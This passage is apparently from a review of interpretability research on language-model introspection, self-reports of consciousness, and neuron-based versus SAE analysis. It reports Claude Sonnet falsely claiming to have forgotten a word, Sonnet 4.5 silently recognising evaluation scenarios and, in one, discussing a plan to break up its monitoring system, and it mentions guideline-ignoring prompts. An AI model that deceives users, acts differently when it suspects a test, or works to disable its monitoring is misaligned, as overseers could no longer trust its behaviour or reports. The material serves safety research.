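These tests rule out a single yes-direction, but not a tendency to say "yes" to certain questions whenever something disturbs the activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found some of this tendency in Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. At one setting, an injection made Qwen say it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of coherent replies. At many layers, it reported an injection in a different model as often as in itself. But at some layers and strengths, Qwen reported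 its own injected thoughts more often than it gave any of these false answers, so part of the effect remains there under the stricter controls.

### Evidence carriers and gates

To find the parts of Gemma that detect an injection, Macar and colleagues first replaced the output of each MLP with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output at layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39 to 24 per cent. They then examined the MLPs using Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, which have about 262,000 latents per layer.

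Each latent's score, calculated with the same formula as in HalluSAE, measures how directly it favours "Yes" over "No" as the first word of the reply. The 200 latents with the most negative scores are called gates, because they promote "No" and have to become less active before Gemma can say "Yes". In ordinary text, the highest-ranked gate, in layer 45, is active just before emphatic negatives, as in "a resounding NO". In the injection test, it is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection grows, even when the injection points in the opposite direction.

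A single latent can't produce that pattern from the injected direction alone, since its input rises on one side and falls on the other. Other latents must respond first. Suppose an injection has strength s, and two earlier latents respond to it in opposite directions:

c₁ = ReLU(s)

c₂ = ReLU(−s)

gate = ReLU(10 − 2c₁ − 2c₂)

In this invented example, the gate has a value of 10 with no injection. At a strength of 3 or −3, one of the earlier latents, c₁ or c₂, has a value of 3 and the gate drops to 4. At 5 or −5, the gate drops to 0. Macar and colleagues found latents in Gemma that work like c₁ and c₂ and called them evidence carriers. They become more active as an injection gets stronger, and their directions lower the input to the gates.

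There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, most of them in the layers just after the injection. Some are specific to a subject, such as a latent for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others, such as latents for interjections and changes of topic in informal writing, respond to many concepts. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on a shared set of gates.

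The team tested each group in two ways, using 100 concepts. They first reset the latents to their normal values during an injection, which for the gates means turning them back up. Then they copied the values from an injection into runs without one:

| Latents | Detection when reset during an injection | Detection when copied into a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gates | fell from 39.5% to 10.1% | rose to 25.1% at most |
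| 441,000 evidence carriers | fell from 38.6% to 13.8% | rose to about 10.5% |
| 200 latents that most favour "Yes" | hardly changed | stayed near zero |

Gemma therefore seems to report a thought mainly because something has suppressed its default "No", much as Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question when a familiar name suppresses its default refusal. The gates are good evidence of a shared mechanism because so few latents have such a large effect in both tests. The carriers are weaker evidence because they make up about 7 per cent of all the latents in the layers after the injection, and resetting so many probably removes much of the injection itself.

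Resetting the carriers also roughly doubled the main gate's activity. This confirms the expected connection, but such an effect was likely because the team had chosen latents that suppress the gates. Resetting a comparison set with weak connections to the gate left the gate's activity almost unchanged.

The gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, which suggests that post-training developed the mechanism. But the team used the chat model's transcoder for both versions, and a poor fit to the base model could weaken the measured response. Replacing whole MLP outputs gave a stronger comparison because it needs no transcoder, and it showed no special role for layer 45 in the base model.

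### Attention heads on a different task

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that transcoder latents may not match Gemma's computation, and that a language model can misjudge free replies. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or at none, and read the answer from the scores of the eleven allowed replies. The smaller Gemma 3 12B identified the right token in 66 per cent of trials on average, and answered "none" in 88 per cent of trials without an injection.

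In Gemma and two other models, a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped determine which token it named. Restoring the 32 heads to their normal output during an injection made the models answer "none" more often.

Macar and colleagues had found no single head that mattered in Gemma 3 27B, and removing whole attention layers had little effect. The two results are compatible because Zou and colleagues searched for heads that work together, and their task requires the model to carry information from one particular token to the answer. In the original task, the injection also reaches the tokens where the reply begins, so attention may matter less. Gemma's accuracy also depended on the choice of labels. It was highest, at 84 per cent, with digits in order and lowest, at 39 per cent, with number words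 in random order.

### Eleven latents that made no difference

A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 4B began by using a residual-stream SAE at layer 22 to compare trials in which the model detected an injected concept with trials in which it missed one. Eleven latents were clearly more active when the model detected the concept. Their automatically generated labels concerned self-monitoring, emotional experience and hedging, which made them plausible parts of an introspection mechanism.

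Setting all eleven latents to zero during an injection did not lower the detection rate, which was 75 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the original trials. Raising them without an injection did not increase false alarms either, as the model claimed to detect something in 35 per cent of these trials, compared with 49 per cent normally. The latents probably become active as the model prepares to report a detection, rather than causing the detection.

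The test used only four concepts and 80 trials for each intervention, so it could have missed a moderate effect. A false-alarm rate of 49 per cent also means that this small model could barely do the task. The search covered only latents that become more active when the model detects an injection, so it would have missed any that become less active, as the gates in the 27B model do. Still, the result agrees with the findings in the 27B model, where latents that promoted "Yes" had no effect and no small group of evidence carriers was necessary.

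### Raising the detection rate

Post-training can also hide the ability to detect a planted concept. Macar and colleagues suspected that chat models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse, so they removed the direction that controls refusals in Gemma 3 27B. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. The gates behaved as before, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism.

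The team got a larger effect by adding a trained bias vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the MLP output at layer 29 on every prompt. They used 400 concepts to train the vector so that Gemma would reply "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and name the concept after an injection, and deny detecting one otherwise. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 75 percentage points, and the share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named the concept rose by 55 points. There were still no false alarms.

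A single vector has little room to store a new mechanism, and this one also helped when the injection came at a later layer. Both facts support the team's view that Gemma already had most of the mechanism it needed and the vector made it more likely to report what it detected. With the vector, the main gate was less active and later latents contributed more to the answer.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

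Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something has happened without having access to what it was. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen's detection rate peaked at 54 per cent and Llama's at 32 per cent, but neither model named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of trials at any layer. Neither reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so a false-alarm rate of a few per cent could have gone undetected.

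Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75 per cent of the time it chose "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21 per cent. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, common and pleasant words, regardless of the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the content, an injection of "trumpets" should at least have led to guesses about music.

Other experiments separated detection from naming more directly. One replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Bread", before the question about injected thoughts. This hint increased correct naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, naming rose by up to 18 points and detection by up to 11. Another experiment stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.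 Correct names also came later in the reply, after 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses. This fits the idea that continued injection gradually pushes the model towards the right word after it has reported a thought.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people make up explanations for mental processes they cannot observe. In Gemma, however, the early stages do respond to content, since different concepts activate different evidence carriers and some concepts are far easier to detect than others. The content could be lost when many carriers act on the same few gates, because the same drop in a gate's activity can come from different carriers. Gemma's more frequent correct answers also suggest that the amount of access varies with the model, or with the method of injecting and scoring.

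### From planted concepts to missing knowledge

Models never encounter concept injection in training, so whatever detects it must have developed for another purpose. Lindsey suggests in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the mechanism may respond when activations differ from those expected in the context.

Such a mechanism might not distinguish a change to the model's activations from an odd prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept but its activations were left alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injected thoughts on these trials. When Llama could also choose "manipulated text" as an answer, it performed near chance. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original result when it only had to say whether there was an injection, but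 it also failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They accept that a model could monitor its own state without knowing what had caused it, so the failure doesn't rule out introspection.

Not knowing a fact is very different from having a concept planted in one's activations, because an unfamiliar name is an ordinary input that need not clash with the context. A model that could detect every injection might therefore still fail to notice that it didn't know the birth date of the person in the question. Declining to answer also doesn't require this kind of introspection. Lindsey cites Haiku's circuit for recognising names as a way for a model to judge what it knows without inspecting its own activations.

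The direction that separates well-detected from poorly detected concepts in Gemma may be connected to self-knowledge. It favours words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Macar and colleagues think it may represent something like confidence, but they did not test whether it predicts wrong answers. A closer test of self-knowledge would plant a signal for missing knowledge and ask the model whether it knew the answer. Ferrando and colleagues came close to this in Gemma 2, where steering with the unknown-name latent made the model less likely to say it knew a name.

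Lindsey also tested a more natural task. Users can write part of a model's reply, and models usually disown a word that doesn't fit. When Lindsey inserted "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, it accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Opus 4.1 therefore seems to check its earlier activations when judging whether it meant to say something. The injection worked best at a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests a separate mechanism.

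Macar and colleagues' bias vector gives the most direct evidence on whether skill at one task carries over to others. The vector did not make Gemma better at recognising hallucinations in HaluEval. Its accuracy stayed at 49 per cent on question answering, which is about chance, and fell from 71 to 68 per cent on summaries. When someone else had written a reply for it, Gemma recognised this only 16 per cent of the time, down from 36 per cent. The vector made Gemma's answers shorter and more assertive, so it claimed more of the planted replies as its own. The team expects broader improvement to require training on many kinds of self-knowledge.

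## Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.3: features behind what a model says about itself

When researchers plant a concept in a model's activations, they know what a correct report would be, but most of what a model says about itself is harder to check. Steering a few latents made Claude 3 Sonnet call itself a person and made Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model from Meta, claim to be conscious. The latents clearly affected the answer in both cases, but what they represent is much less clear.

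### Questions about Sonnet itself

Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet four questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?" They listed the most active latents from their smallest dictionary, leaving out any that were also active when a user asked about the weather. The weather question had the same chat format, so this removed latents that respond to chats in general.

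Among the 12 latents on the list were ones for:

- people who answer "I'm fine" without meaning it
- ghosts, souls and angels
- an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity
- being trapped or confined
- statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions
- fictional characters who realise that they are fictional

Others were more mundane, such as latents for first-person pronouns, negation and service work. Templeton and colleagues infer that Sonnet's representation of its assistant character draws on common stories about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. They also warn that active latents for dangerous AI and consciousness do not mean that Sonnet has malicious goals or is conscious. Latents for emotions might be active because Sonnet is telling a user that it has no emotions.

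The weather question is a limited control because it isn't about anyone's feelings. The "I'm fine" latent might be just as active if the user asked how a friend was doing. Asking the same four questions about a named person, and about a different AI, would show which latents are specific to Sonnet.

The team also tested another latent, which was active across many chats and responds to dialogue and assistants in ordinary text. They fixed it at minus two times its maximum and asked Sonnet, "Who are you?" Sonnet normally replied that it was an AI created by Anthropic, but with steering it called itself a person who was there to help. The latent seems to support the assistant character, although this is a single example with a value outside the latent's normal range.

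### A word that Sonnet claimed to forget

Templeton and colleagues also asked Sonnet to forget a word, and Sonnet falsely claimed that it had. A transformer cannot forget a word on request, because the word is still in the conversation and attention can still reach it.

The team noticed that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before Sonnet's reply. In ordinary text, this latent responds to passages such as one about a man in "a terrible quandary". When the team fixed it at twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word it had been asked to forget and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

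The team had not expected a latent for conflict to matter here, which supports the argument that SAEs can find properties nobody thought to look for. They also built difference-of-means probes from the few examples they had used to find such latents. They could not interpret these probes, and most failed to steer Sonnet as expected, but probes built from so few examples are a weak baseline for judging SAEs.

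Sonnet may have been writing what a cooperative assistant would say, without representing the statement as false, in which case it was not knowingly lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar problem about tests in which a model plays a deceptive character, since the model may have no deceptive intent to detect. The conflict latent could also have been active because the request was awkward, rather than because Sonnet felt torn about lying. Researchers could test this by asking Sonnet to do something equally odd that it can do, such as avoiding a certain word, and seeing whether the latent is just as active.

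### The idea of a state, a belief about it and the state itself

The conflict latent could represent at least three things. It could represent the general idea of conflict, which Sonnet would also use when writing about a conflicted character in a novel. It could represent a belief that Sonnet itself is in conflict. Or it could track a real state of Sonnet, such as two incompatible replies being almost equally likely.

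Steering cannot distinguish these three cases, because raising the latent could change Sonnet's answer in any of them. A latent that represents a belief about Sonnet should respond differently to the same statement about another AI, and should also affect other answers that follow from the belief. To show that a latent tracks a real state, researchers have to change the state while keeping the question the same. For the forgotten word, they could block attention to it so that Sonnet really loses access, then check whether the latent and the answer change to match.

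In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counts a model's statement about itself as evidence only if it depends on the state it describes and refers to the model that produced it. Lindsey also requires the first condition for introspection. Šekrst applies both conditions to an experiment by Kim and colleagues, who built a steering direction from the difference between replies that affirm consciousness and replies that deny it. Adding the direction changed what the model claimed. In Šekrst's view, this shows that the claim depends on an internal step that leads to it, but not on any state it describes.

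Šekrst's own experiments suggest that a model can acquire the idea of an AI well before it describes itself as one. The base version of OLMo 2, with 1 billion parameters, referred to an AI in the third person in 29 per cent of its continuations. For every 100 of these, there were only about 6 in which it wrote as an AI in the first person, and 74 per cent of the first-person cases came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. After post-training, there were 195 first-person continuations for every 100 third-person ones.

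The description also depended on the prompt. When Šekrst asked the post-trained model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day, such as one with a jog through a park, in 24 of 25 attempts. Removing the chat formatting changed its self-descriptions more than any rewording of the questions did. These models are tiny compared with Sonnet, but the result is consistent with a self-description that belongs to the assistant role and appears when the format triggers it.

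### Deception latents and claims of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tested whether models' claims of experience are role-play. They prompted seven commercial models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models described one in 66 to 100 per cent of trials. After control prompts, such as one about Roman history, six of the seven almost never did. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, described an experience in every trial even with no earlier prompt.

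They could not steer those models, so they used Llama 3.3 70B, whose latents were available through a Goodfire service. They picked latents whose labels concerned deception or role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". After the self-focus prompt, they asked Llama to answer honestly whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment. They then steered with each latent at values from −0.6 to 0.6.

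Lowering any one of the six latents they present made Llama answer yes nearly every time, and raising it made yes answers much rarer. In a further test, they changed two to four latents at once. Llama claimed to be conscious in 48 of 50 trials with the latents lowered and in 8 of 50 with them raised.

The team also steered Llama on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were truthful 44 per cent of the time with the latents lowered and 20 per cent with them raised. Lowering them gave more truthful answers in 28 of the 29 categories the team could compare. Raising the latents could have damaged Llama's answers, so the score without steering is needed to tell whether lowering them made it more truthful than usual.

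Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims of experience were role-play, raising the latents for role-play should have produced more claims. It produced fewer, so they suggest that "the models may be roleplaying their denials of experience rather than their affirmations". They do not conclude that Llama is conscious. They accept that it might draw on human descriptions of experience without representing this as pretence, in which case the latents would not reveal that it was doing so.

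They find further support in how similarly the commercial models described themselves. When asked for five adjectives after the self-focus prompt, the models gave sets with an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.587 to 0.628 after the controls. But one of Gemini's sets was "focused, present, recursive, self-referential, disciplined", and every word except "recursive" echoes the prompt. Models that repeat the same instructions will give similar descriptions regardless of their internal states.

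The forum essay *Claude and performative uncertainty* applies Berg and colleagues' reading to Claude, arguing that Anthropic has trained Claude to hide what it believes. The essay acknowledges that nobody steered a Claude model in this experiment.

### Other explanations for Llama's answers

The latents may not represent what their labels describe. One of the six is labelled as being about instructions to stay in a role by concealing an artificial nature, so raising it should make Llama hide that it is a machine. Instead, Llama claimed consciousness less often, and typical replies with raised latents described it as a machine or a program. Berg and colleagues treat such reversals as a sign that the denials are pretence, but a wrong label would explain the reversals just as well. Steering the Qwen latent linked to AI disclaimers also didn't have the effect its label predicted.

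Researchers can avoid relying on labels by choosing latents for their effects. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) collected 112 latents that, when steered, changed whether a model revealed a secret key. However, this method would also select latents for secrecy or refusal that have nothing to do with lying.

Steering might also weaken denials that Llama learned in post-training. Šekrst found that the phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the example conversations used to train OLMo 2, but only 0.28 times per billion in a large pretraining collection. A prompt can reverse such trained denials. OLMo denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured denials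 in 115 models and also found that they depend on what was said earlier in the conversation.

To test this explanation, Berg and colleagues steered Llama on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts. Lowering the latents did not make the model produce harmful content, so it probably does not loosen safety training in general. But post-training may teach a model to deny consciousness separately from teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, and steering could weaken one behavior without the other.

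Making a model less likely to deny being conscious need not damage its other abilities either. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that removing a safety direction from three small Llama and Gemma models raised their average score for claiming consciousness from 2.45 to about 4.65 without changing their accuracy on standard benchmarks.

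A third possibility is that lowering the latents simply makes Llama more likely to say yes. The control prompts are some evidence against this, since Llama made no claims of experience after them, whether the latents were lowered or raised. But there were only 20 trials for each prompt and direction of steering, and a push towards "yes" could be invisible if Llama's denials were firm enough. Moving from 16 to 96 per cent multiplies the odds of a claim by:

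(0.96/0.04) ÷ (0.16/0.84) = 126

If Llama would otherwise have made a claim 0.01 per cent of the time, the same change in odds would raise the rate to only about 1.2 per cent, and twenty trials would probably contain no claims.

### Checking the answers against a truth probe

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, suggest that steering may change what the model believes instead of stopping it from lying. They trained probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. In some training examples, they told the model to always answer yes or always answer no, so a probe could not succeed just by predicting the reply.

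The most reliable probe, a logistic regression, passed a check using subjects such as fraud, which Qwen3 32B denied knowing about but very probably did. The probe gave "yes" a probability close to 1 on these questions. On 51 questions about experience, however, its results mostly matched the models' answers that humans are sentient and the models are not.

Kaiser and Enderby also tried a self-focus prompt similar to Berg and colleagues'. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size as the one Berg and colleagues steered, the prompt raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.22 to 0.45. The probe's average rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. Most of the increase in the models' answers came from a few questions, such as whether the model could attend to its own mental states.

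This is evidence against the idea that the self-focus prompt uncovers a hidden belief in being conscious, but it depends on one kind of probe. Two other kinds mostly tracked whatever answer the model had to give. Kaiser and Enderby did not steer with deception latents, so their results do not show what happened to Llama's beliefs in the original experiment. They propose combining the two methods.

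That combination would distinguish between some of the explanations, and simple changes to the questions would distinguish between others. The October 2025 version of Berg and colleagues' paper reports neither a comparison with random latents nor a test on unrelated yes-or-no questions.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's denials are pretence | Measure the latents and a truth probe during denials without steering | The latents are active and the probe favours "yes" |
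| The labels are wrong | Measure the latents on known lies and on honest answers | The latents are no more active on lies |
| Steering loosens trained denials | Ask about other things models learn to deny, such as having opinions | Those denials become rarer too |
| Steering makes "yes" more likely | Ask unrelated questions, and also "Is it true that you are not conscious?" | Llama says yes to these as well |
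| Steering changes Llama's belief | Apply the truth probe with and without steering | The probe moves from "no" to "yes" |

More than one explanation could be right, and random latents would be a useful comparison for all of them. Even the strongest evidence of pretence would show only what Llama believes about itself. Nobody knows which internal state would make a claim of experience true, so researchers cannot vary that state as they could vary Sonnet's access to a word.

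### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Researchers can more easily check a model's view of its situation, because they know whether they are testing it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an SAE trained on the middle layer of that model partway through post-training. The SAE worked about equally well on other versions, so the team could use it to compare an early post-training version with the final one. They ran both on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, such as a chance to delete incriminating files, and looked for the latents whose average activation had risen most.

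Four of the latents that rose most were for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety and the Rationalist movement, an online community interested in AI safety. All four were active on the opening emails of a blackmail scenario. In one set of scenarios, the team measured only the prompts, so Sonnet 4.5 writing that it was being tested could not have caused the increase there.

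Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in more than 80 per cent of its replies to that set. It did so in only 10 per cent of its replies to another set, about financial crime, yet the latent for fake content had the third-largest increase there. The figures for financial crime also include activations on the replies, so the few that mentioned a test may account for part of the rise.

The team found another sign of unspoken suspicion by exaggerating the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and the earlier Sonnet 4. For each possible next token, they calculated:

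amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

With α = 1, a token that scores 3 in the new model and 2 in the old one gets an amplified score of 4. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discussed a plan to break up its monitoring system and did not mention a test. The amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have been close to making such a remark, though amplification could also have exaggerated a general habit of mentioning tests.

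Steering against these and related directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often and, in some scenarios, misbehave more.

Anthropic suggests that the model could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition later became more prominent. But a latent for fictional content represents a property of the text, so it should also be active when a user asks for help with a novel. The model would need a further inference to get from "this email looks invented" to "I am being tested". The scenarios that Anthropic measured using only their prompts also closely resembled ones used in training, so part of the increase may reflect a familiar style. A latent for the belief that the model is being tested should be active when a realistic prompt plainly states that it is a test, and inactive when a user asks for help with a novel.

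On questions about Sonnet 4.5's opinions, post-training reduced the activation of a latent for AI self-reflection more than that of any other latent. Anthropic thinks training may have made the model less inclined to answer reflectively about itself. This doesn't necessarily mean the model had less information about itself.

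## Neurons and written descriptions: other ways to read the same states

Claude Sonnet 4.5's latents did not show whether the model suspected a test or had only noticed that an email looked invented. With an SAE, researchers can describe an activation only in terms of the latents in its dictionary, and they then have to work out what each latent means. Two other approaches attracted attention in 2026. One returns to studying the model's own neurons, which need no dictionary, and the other trains a language model to describe an activation in sentences.

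### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron in an MLP reads the residual stream, computes one number and multiplies it by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector. The MLP adds the result to the residual stream:

contribution = a × w

The activation a changes from token to token, but the output vector w stays the same. If a is negative, the neuron adds a vector in the direction opposite to w. Researchers can therefore judge a neuron by the texts that make it active, or by the words it makes more likely.

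A description of when a neuron is active can miss what the neuron does to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects look unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. But in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

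To read such contributions, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures how a small change in the activation at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts. The average is a table of numbers, J, that converts a vector at that layer into its typical effect on the output:

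word scores = U × J × w

Here U is the table the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector tends to make the model write, now or later in the text. The lens works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

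This changes how to read the 2024 comparison in which Claude 3 Opus explained Sonnet's latents much better than its neurons. An explanation based on when a neuron is active would miss what the "John" neuron contributes. The comparison still matters for detection, because one can't tell from that neuron's activity whether a text is about passwords or the Bible. Latents can also have unclear outputs, as Liu and Deng found for most of those in Gemma 2. A fairer comparison would score neurons and latents from the same model on both when they are active and what they output.

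Unlike an SAE, the lens can also separate information a model is ready to put into words from information it only uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude still wrote fluently without the first kind but struggled with complex internal reasoning. Researchers could use the lens to check whether a signal for an unfamiliar name is of the first kind. But the lens produces single words, and a word such as "fake" is as ambiguous as Sonnet 4.5's latent for fake content.

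### Goodfire's case for neurons, and a reply

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for most unreadable neurons. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had rated only 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model as interpretable.

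Better tools account for some of the difference. One tool examined only earlier text, so it assigned unrelated jobs to a neuron for the Titanic that was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata also argues that neurons pick up related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included, and Cammarata calls it a rough guide.

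The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many MLPs, known as experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neurons would be active in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, however, and closely related passages would be harder to tell apart.

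In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons that Gemma 3 needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest version to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest version has 62 layers, so this is about 4,600 neurons per layer, whereas an SAE typically uses a few dozen to a few hundred latents. The SAE's list is shorter partly because it leaves more out, as the tests of GPT-4's reconstructions showed.

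The number of neurons may matter less when researchers trace a particular answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs, and built a method for tracing circuits on them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a separate objection. If how readable neurons are depends on the texts used to judge them, descriptions based on ordinary text may fail in the unfamiliar situations that safety researchers most need to understand.

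The main advantage of neurons for hallucination research is that they are already part of the model, so researchers can compare the same neuron before and after fine-tuning. They don't have to apply an old dictionary to a changed model, as *MoRFI* did. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used this comparison to help an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

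The drawback of using neurons is that the list of units for each token is longer and leaves out what attention contributes. There may also be no single neuron for a broad property such as missing knowledge.

### H-Neurons: a small set that predicts wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons linked to hallucination in six models. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured each neuron's share of its MLP's output while the model was writing the words that contained the answer:

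share = ‖a × w‖ ÷ ‖total MLP output‖

A linear probe with an L1 penalty learned to predict wrong answers from these shares. The penalty set most neurons' weights to zero, and the team called those with positive weights H-Neurons. The table shows the accuracy of the probe for five of the models, with the accuracy for the same number of random neurons in brackets:

| Model | H-Neurons per million | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented things |
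|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 350 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 180 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

For Gemma 3 4B, the share is about 35 of its 348,160 neurons. A signal this small is easy to monitor, and it carried over from trivia to biomedical questions. But in Llama 3.1 8B it failed for invented things, such as a made-up medicine, which are among the clearest cases of confabulation. It also comes later than the "unknown" latent in Gemma 2B, which predicted errors before the answer began.

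Gao and colleagues tested what H-Neurons do by multiplying their activations by values from 0 to 3. Higher values generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give up a right answer when challenged and obey harmful instructions, though there were exceptions. The team concludes that H-Neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one result. They acknowledge that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination well.

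Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search with stricter labels in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma. Detection worked again, and in Gemma only nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia. Zeroing those nine lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. The specific effect was therefore about one point, and it made accuracy worse rather than better. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so some of the drop could come from Gemma declining more often. But doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0 per cent.

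Cavus and colleagues also found that the chosen neurons were not unique. Of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma across three question sets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When two neurons are nearly always active together, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and discard the other, more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that overlapped by only 45 to 69 per cent on average. Using neurons instead of latents therefore doesn't remove the problem of different runs choosing different units.

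H-Neurons seem to arise in pretraining. Gao and colleagues applied the probes from the chat models directly to the base models, where they still predicted wrong answers better than chance. Post-training also changed these neurons' weights less than it changed most other neurons' weights. This agrees with the finding that Gemma's familiarity signal already exists in its base model. The probes' success on the base models doesn't show that the tendency to comply also comes from pretraining, because the probes would transfer just as well if the neurons only tracked how obscure a question was.

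### Turning an activation into words and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of latents with a short written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

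text = verbaliser(x)

x̂ = reconstructor(text)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

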